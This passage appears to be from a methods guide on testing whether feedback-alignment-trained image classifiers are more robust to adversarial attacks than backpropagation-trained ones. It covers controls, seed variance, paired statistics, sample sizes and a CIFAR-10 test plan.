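A control at 80 degrees per step thus ends up following the gradient fairly closely, while an FA network with persistent errors does not. The control's errors are variance in the gradient estimate, and the FA network's persistent errors are bias. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, in *How gradient estimator variance and bias impact learning in neural networks*, report that both can impair learning on the training data, but that some of either can help a network generalise. The best amounts depend on the network's size, the sparsity of its activity, the size of the gradient and the curvature of the loss, so adding one arbitrary amount of noise to BP is a poor test.

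To imitate persistent errors, the experimenter can replace the random vector $u$ with $R_l\,G_l$, where $G_l$ is the layer's gradient in matrix form and $R_l$ is a random matrix that stays fixed during training, and leave the rest of the construction unchanged. Similar gradients then produce similar errors, as in FA, but the feedback still passes through the exact transposed weights.

Moskovitz and colleagues used a training method that could provide another control for FA. They trained with BP but added a small penalty that pulled the forward weights towards fixed random matrices, aligning the two about as closely as FA does. The penalty raised a nine-layer network's error on CIFAR-10 only from 11.0 to 11.2 percent. Attacking such a network would show whether alignment with random matrices affects robustness when the gradients are exact.

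The results of these controls are easiest to read together, at matched clean accuracy and under the same attacks.

| BP network that becomes as robust as the new rule's network | Most likely reason for the advantage |
|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate and weight decay | The original BP network was poorly tuned |
| Shortened steps, no noise | The rule takes smaller steps along the gradient |
| Noise in the images | Training on altered images smooths the function |
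| New random gradient errors at each step | Inexact updates in general |
| Persistent gradient errors only | A lasting bias in the updates, whatever its source |
| Weights pulled towards random matrices | The alignment that FA forces on the weights |
| None of them | Something more specific to the rule |

The last row would be the most interesting result for supporters of a learning rule, but it requires controls that trained properly, which an equal angle does not guarantee. *Random Feedback Alignment Algorithms to train Neural Networks* (Chu and Bacho, 2023) found that FA can perform poorly even when its updates align well with the gradient. If a control reaches 40 percent clean accuracy and the new rule 68 percent, the experimenter can learn little about the source of the errors from their robust accuracies. The experimenter then has to compare the two at an earlier stage of the new rule's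 training, or retune the control's learning rate and report the change in step length.

### Adversarial training as a yardstick

A BP network of the same architecture, adversarially trained at the budget used in the test, shows how much robustness that architecture can reach with a known method. One can then express the new rule's gain as a share of the gain from adversarial training:

$$s=\frac{\mathrm{RA}_{\text{new}}-\mathrm{RA}_{\mathrm{BP}}}{\mathrm{RA}_{\text{adv}}-\mathrm{RA}_{\mathrm{BP}}} .$$

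A gain of 4 points is substantial if adversarial training adds 8 points to a small network, and minor if it adds 40.

The share of adversarial training's gain that tuning achieves depends heavily on the attack. For a single ResNet-18, Zimmer and Karame's best hyperparameter settings raised accuracy under transfer from 8 to 51 percent, while adversarial training reached 69 percent, so tuning achieved 70 percent of the gain. Under Square, tuning raised accuracy from 28 to 30 percent and adversarial training reached 68 percent, so tuning achieved only 5 percent of the gain. Reporting only the transfer attack could make tuning look like a serious rival to adversarial training. The share should therefore be calculated from each network's robust accuracy under all the attacks combined.

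## Seeds, sample sizes and the verdict

Two networks trained with the same learning rule rarely score the same under attack. Training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, many attacks make random choices, and the test images are only a sample. A gap between feedback alignment (FA) and backpropagation (BP) is evidence about the rules only if it is larger than this random variation would produce.

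### Where chance enters

| Source of chance | What it changes | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test images | The score of every network | Many images, the same ones for both rules |
| Initial forward weights | Each trained network | Several runs, with both rules starting from the same weights in each |
| Order and random alteration of training images | Each trained network | The same order for both rules within a run, a new one for the next run |
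| Random feedback matrices | FA networks only | A new draw for every run |
| Search for the learning rate and other settings | All networks of one rule together | More than one search per rule |
| Random starts and proposals of the attack | The measured score, not the network | Restarts, and a repeat with other random numbers |

A seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator, usually controls everything in this list except the test images.

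*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured several of these sources on five learning tasks, with 200 training runs for each source. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training images and roughly the same as the search for settings. The study measured ordinary performance, so the proportions may differ under attack.

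The feedback matrices are easy to overlook because BP has none. If every FA network in a study uses the same matrices, the result may hold only for those matrices. To measure their influence, an experimenter can train several FA networks with the same initial forward weights and image order, redrawing only the feedback matrices for each network.

Two networks trained with different rules can start from different weights even when they share a seed. Bouthillier and colleagues found that their version of PyTorch used one global random number generator, which made it hard to seed parts of a model separately. An FA layer draws a feedback matrix as well as its forward weights, so the two networks will probably get different forward weights from the same seed. Copying the forward weights from one network to the other before training solves this.

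### Many images, one network

Suppose a network classifies half of 500 attacked images correctly. The 95 percent interval for its accuracy extends about 4.4 points either way:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{500}} \approx 0.044 .$$

At an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 images and 1.0 point with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout used 500 images for their black-box attacks. They report no standard deviations, and their example configuration fixes a single seed.

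The interval shows how much the result might vary if the same network were tested on other images, but not if the network were retrained from another seed, because the experiment used only one network. Testing one network on a thousand images gives a good estimate of that network's robustness, but not of how robust networks trained with the same rule usually are.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, show how much the seed can matter. They trained ten small ResNets on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, and stopped each at a test accuracy of about 99.4 percent. For each network, they took 100 images and gave a leading verifier five minutes per image to prove that no adversarial example existed. At a perturbation budget of 0.007, the mean verified accuracy was 54.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks,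 compared with 0.057 points for clean accuracy.

When Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other (correlation 0.986), so the choice of images does not explain this spread. The budget explains part of it. Mean verified accuracy fell from 81.6 percent at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3 percent at 0.008, so a network whose accuracy curve lies 0.001 further to the right scores about 30 points higher in the middle of that range. At a single budget, a tiny difference in distance to the decision boundary can therefore produce a large difference in accuracy. Some of the spread may also come from how easily the verifier handles each network, rather than from true robustness.

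Other measurements are far more stable. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) studied classifiers that decide by a vote over noisy copies of each image. For the basic training method, it reports an average certified radius of 0.9108 on MNIST, with a standard deviation of 0.0003 over five seeds. In language-model fine-tuning, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error of a 1,000-item test. Nobody can tell in advance how much results for FA networks will vary between runs, so the experimenter has to measure it.

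### Separating luck with images from real differences

Even when several runs are available, their scores vary partly because each network happens to get different borderline images right. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, gives a formula that removes this part. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong. If the networks' errors on different images were independent, the variance of test accuracy would be the sum below divided by $n^2$. Any excess comes from real differences between networks:

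$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(\text{test accuracy}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\Big).$$

Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would have given 0.145. So the real differences between networks had a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. After 4 passes, the standard deviation was 0.56 points overall and 0.52 for the real differences.

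The same formula works for robust accuracy if an image counts as wrong whenever any attack fools the network on it. Jordan did not run attacks, but two of the results suggest that robust accuracy will vary more than clean accuracy. First, briefly trained networks had real differences in accuracy, which matters when a BP network stops early to match FA. Second, real differences grew when the test images did not resemble the training images, from 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs to 0.257 on sketches. Attacked images differ from the training images in another way, so the second result is a reason to expect more variation under attack but does not establish it.

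### What five seeds can show

With $S$ runs and a standard deviation of $s$ between their scores, the 95 percent interval for the rule's mean is

$$\pm\; t_{S-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt S},$$

where $t_{S-1}$ corrects for the fact that $s$ is itself an estimate. For five seeds it is 2.776. A standard deviation of 1.57 points then gives an interval of about 1.9 points either way, which is tight enough for most purposes. A standard deviation of 34 points gives about 42 points either way, which is no use at all.

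A standard deviation as large as 34 points usually means that the runs fall into groups. If four networks have a robust accuracy of zero and one has 76 percent, the standard deviation is 34 points and the confidence interval runs from −27 to 57 percent. The mean is 15 percent, which describes none of the five networks. A network that stands out this far has probably stalled the attack, and the experimenter should attack it again before averaging the scores. With so few runs, a paper can print every score.

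### The 1/32 pattern

Berriche and colleagues state that they attacked 5,000 images per dataset. Their tables of clean accuracy and of accuracy under two black-box attacks have 120 entries. Apart from rounding, 119 of these are multiples of 1/32, or 3.125 points, such as 84.37, 90.62, 93.75 and 96.87. The exception, 3.15, appears to be a misprint for 3.12. The largest white-box gap in the paper, 71.88 points, is also a multiple of 1/32 (23/32).

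Accuracies measured on 5,000 images would almost always fall between these values. Even with 64 images, about half the entries should be odd multiples of 1/64. The study fine-tuned its networks in batches of 32, so each entry may come from one batch of 32 images. This is an unconfirmed inference from the published numbers.

The same explanation fits another odd result. The ResNet-18 fine-tuned with BP classified 53.12 percent of clean MS COCO images correctly but 68.7 percent under the Boundary attack. An attack cannot raise accuracy on the same images if those the network already misclassifies count as errors, as they should. If the figures came from two separate batches of 32 images, they would correspond to 17 and 22 correct classifications, an unremarkable difference.

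If 32 images lie behind an entry, its uncertainty is large. The simple formula works badly for small samples near 100 percent, and for 93.75 percent it gives an upper limit of 102 percent. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\,p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}\,}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z=1.96 .$$

With $p=30/32$ and $n=32$, the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from about 80 to 98 percent. Two results near 50 percent, from separate batches of this size, would have to differ by about 25 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. In the HopSkipJump results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 15.6 percent for BP and 18.7 percent for uSF would be five and six images out of 32.

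This weakens the black-box results as evidence that the rules are equally robust, because a single comparison could miss a 20-point advantage. But the even split over many comparisons is still evidence against a large, consistent advantage. The white-box gap of 23 images in 32 is too large to be explained by the choice of images. The main doubt about that gap is still the gradient that the attack used.

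### Comparing the rules in pairs

Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Only images on which the networks disagree affect the difference. Let $b$ be the number of attacked images that only the FA network classifies correctly, and $c$ the number that only the BP network does. The difference in robust accuracy and its standard error are

$$\hat D=\frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} .$$

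Suppose that, of 1,000 images, both networks withstand the attacks on 450, FA alone on 80, BP alone on 50 and neither on 420. Robust accuracy is 53 percent for FA and 50 percent for BP. The paired interval for the difference is 0.8 to 5.2 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give an interval of −1.4 to 7.4 points, which includes zero.

Pairing helps less when the networks fail on different images. According to *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019), networks that differ only in their initial weights have different vulnerable spots but withstand attacks about equally well overall. Disagreement on individual images is therefore normal and does not show that two learning rules differ in robustness.

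Each FA network can also be paired with a BP network that has the same initial forward weights and sees the images in the same order. The analysis then uses the difference within each pair. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend this because random variation shared by both networks cancels out. The two networks may soon diverge, in which case pairing helps little, but it takes no extra compute. *Revisiting Batch Norm Initialization* (2021) is a good example from another field, with 15 seeds per setting and a one-sided paired t-test. A two-sided test suits FA better, because FA could also be less robust than BP.

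With $S$ pairs of networks and $n$ shared images, the variance of the average difference is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat D)\approx\frac{\tau^2}{S}+\frac{\omega^2}{n}+\frac{\nu^2}{Sn} .$$

Here $\tau$ is the real variation in the difference from one pair to the next, $\omega$ is the variation in FA's average advantage from one image to the next, and $\nu$ is the remaining variation. If $\tau$ is 5 points and there is only one pair, adding images cannot reduce the uncertainty below 5 points.

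### Resampling seeds and images together

A hierarchical bootstrap estimates the combined uncertainty without a formula. It needs a table with one row per network and one column per image, where each cell records whether that network withstood every attack on that image.

1. Draw $S$ pairs of networks at random from the $S$ available, with replacement, so that some pairs appear twice and others not at all.
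2. Draw $n$ images in the same way, and use this one draw for all the networks.
3. Compute the average difference in robust accuracy between FA and BP.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

Every network gets the same draw of images because all the networks share one test set. Many versions of this method draw new images for each network, which suits experiments where each network has its own test set. Here, separate draws would make the effect of an easy or difficult test set seem to average out across networks, and the interval would be too narrow.

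The bootstrap also underestimates uncertainty when there are few seeds. If variation between pairs dominates, its interval is about 63 percent as wide as the t-interval with five pairs and about 82 percent as wide with ten. With fewer than about 20 pairs, it is safer to calculate both intervals and report the wider one.

### How many seeds

The number of pairs depends on the smallest difference $\Delta$ worth detecting and on $s_D$, the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting $\Delta$ at the usual 5 percent level, the experimenter needs about

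$$S \approx 7.85\,\Big(\frac{s_D}{\Delta}\Big)^2+2 .$$

Detecting a difference of 5 points takes 4 pairs of runs if the standard deviation is 2 points, 10 pairs if it is 5, and 34 pairs if it is 10. If it is 34, detection would take about 365 pairs, and it would be wiser to find out why the runs vary so much.

A small pilot study can estimate $s_D$, but only roughly. If five pilot pairs give a standard deviation of 5, the true value could be from 3 to 14. Raising the estimate by half before using the formula gives some protection against an underestimate, and here leads to 20 pairs.

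Bouthillier and colleagues instead measure how often method A beats method B in a single pair of runs. They suggest calling A better only if the evidence rules out a rate of 50 percent and is compatible with a rate of at least 75 percent. Detecting a true rate of 75 percent takes 29 pairs, with false positive and false negative rates of 5 percent each. In their simulations, comparing one run of each method missed about three quarters of real improvements and found an improvement in about one in ten cases where none existed.

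Extra seeds do not average out randomness that all the runs share. If every run uses settings from one search, and their scores therefore have correlation $\rho$, then $k$ runs give only as much information as $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With $\rho=0.2$, 20 runs are equivalent to about 4 independent runs, and no number of runs is equivalent to more than 5. Repeating the search for every run would solve this, but for 100 runs it took Bouthillier and colleagues 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for a single search. Two or three searches per rule are a practical compromise.

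### No difference found, or no difference

An experiment with too few seeds will usually find no significant difference, whether or not one exists, so that result does not show that the rules are equally robust. To show that, the experimenter must choose a margin beforehand, for example 5 points, and show that the difference lies within it. The usual equivalence test computes a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference and checks whether it lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one against each end of the margin.

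Suppose FA is 1 point ahead in each of two experiments. In the first, the 90 percent interval runs from −1 to 3, so the rules are equivalent within 5 points. In the second, it runs from −9 to 11, which is consistent with both a useful gain and a serious loss. A paper could truthfully report no significant difference in either case. An interval from 1 to 4 would mean that FA probably has a real advantage, but one smaller than the 5-point margin.

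The margin should reflect how large a difference in robustness would matter in practice, judged against how much robustness adversarial training adds to the same network. Choosing it after seeing the result defeats its purpose.

### A test plan for FA against BP on CIFAR-10

The plan below uses ResNet-20, for which Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout provide a training recipe. The number of pairs assumes the pilot result used above.

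| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| FA networks | 20, each with new initial weights, image order and feedback matrices |
| BP networks | 20, each with the initial weights and image order of its FA partner |
| Matched BP networks | A saved early state of each BP network, within 1 point of its FA partner's clean validation accuracy |
| Yardstick | 3 adversarially trained BP networks |
| Starting recipe | Batches of 128, 250 passes, learning rate divided by 10 after passes 100, 150 and 200 |
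| Search | Two searches per rule, 30 trials each with SGD and with Adam, judged by clean accuracy on 5,000 held-out training images |
| Test images | The same 1,000 for all networks, 100 per class |
| Budgets | 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 in units of 1/255, then 0.1, 0.5 and 1 |
| Pilot | 5 further pairs, which take no part in the final comparison |

BP will probably pass FA's accuracy of about 70 percent early in training, so the program should save checkpoints often during the first few epochs. The pilot also determines the main budget, which should leave the matched BP networks with about half their clean accuracy.

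The attacks then follow in this order, with the same settings for every network:

1. Copy the weights into ordinary layers, compare the scores with those of the original, and check the gradient by finite differences. Run PGD once through the training software as well, to measure the effect of the pseudo-gradient.
2. Add random noise of each size, and confirm that PGD brings accuracy to zero at a budget of 1.
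3. Record the margins, then run Auto-PGD on the raw scores with the Carlini–Wagner and DLR losses, 100 steps and five restarts.
4. Run the full AutoAttack suite.
5. Transfer adversarial images from the five BP networks of the pilot.
6. Run Square and HopSkipJump, with 20,000 queries each, on the images that no attack has yet broken.

If step 5 or 6 lowers the robust accuracy of any group of networks by more than 1 point, the experimenter reruns the gradient attacks on all the networks with twice as many steps and restarts.

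The primary outcome is the mean difference in robust accuracy between the FA networks and their matched BP partners, at the main budget and under all attacks combined. Before training the 20 pairs, the experimenter writes down this outcome, the 5-point margin and the method for computing the interval. All other comparisons are secondary. Choosing one primary outcome in advance limits false positives. The benchmark of Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout covers five rules, two optimisers and six attacks, which gives 60 comparisons with BP. If no rule differed from BP, about three would still look significant at the 5 percent level.

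In the table, intervals are for the difference FA minus BP. They are 95 percent intervals except in the test for equivalence.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| FA leads under the pseudo-gradient but not on the copied network | The wrong gradient caused the apparent robustness |
| Accuracy stays above zero at a budget of 1, or a gradient-free attack beats the gradient attacks by a wide margin | No verdict until the attack is repaired |
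| A few FA networks look very robust and the others do not | No verdict until stronger attacks have tried those few |
| The 90 percent interval lies between −5 and 5 | Equivalent within the margin, even if a small difference is real |
| The interval includes zero and the 90 percent interval extends beyond the margin | Inconclusive, and more pairs are needed |
| The interval lies below zero and the 90 percent interval extends below −5 | FA is less robust |
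| FA leads the fully trained BP networks but not the matched ones | Lower accuracy or shorter training explains the lead |
| FA leads the matched BP networks but not the fully trained ones | FA offers no practical gain over ordinary BP |
| FA leads both, but a tuned or noisy BP control catches up | The gain is real but does not need FA |
| FA leads both by an interval above 5 points, the attacks have converged, and no control that trained properly catches up | Supports the claim that FA makes this network more robust |

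For example, the matched BP networks might keep 35 percent accuracy at 1/255, the fully trained ones 38 percent and the FA networks 50 percent. The primary difference, between FA and matched BP, would then be 15 points, with an interval of perhaps 11 to 19. If further attacks lowered each accuracy by less than a point and the best control reached only 40 percent, the claim would have passed this test for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at that budget. A stronger attack could still overturn the result unless verification had settled the comparison. Publishing the copied weights would let other researchers try stronger attacks and verification.
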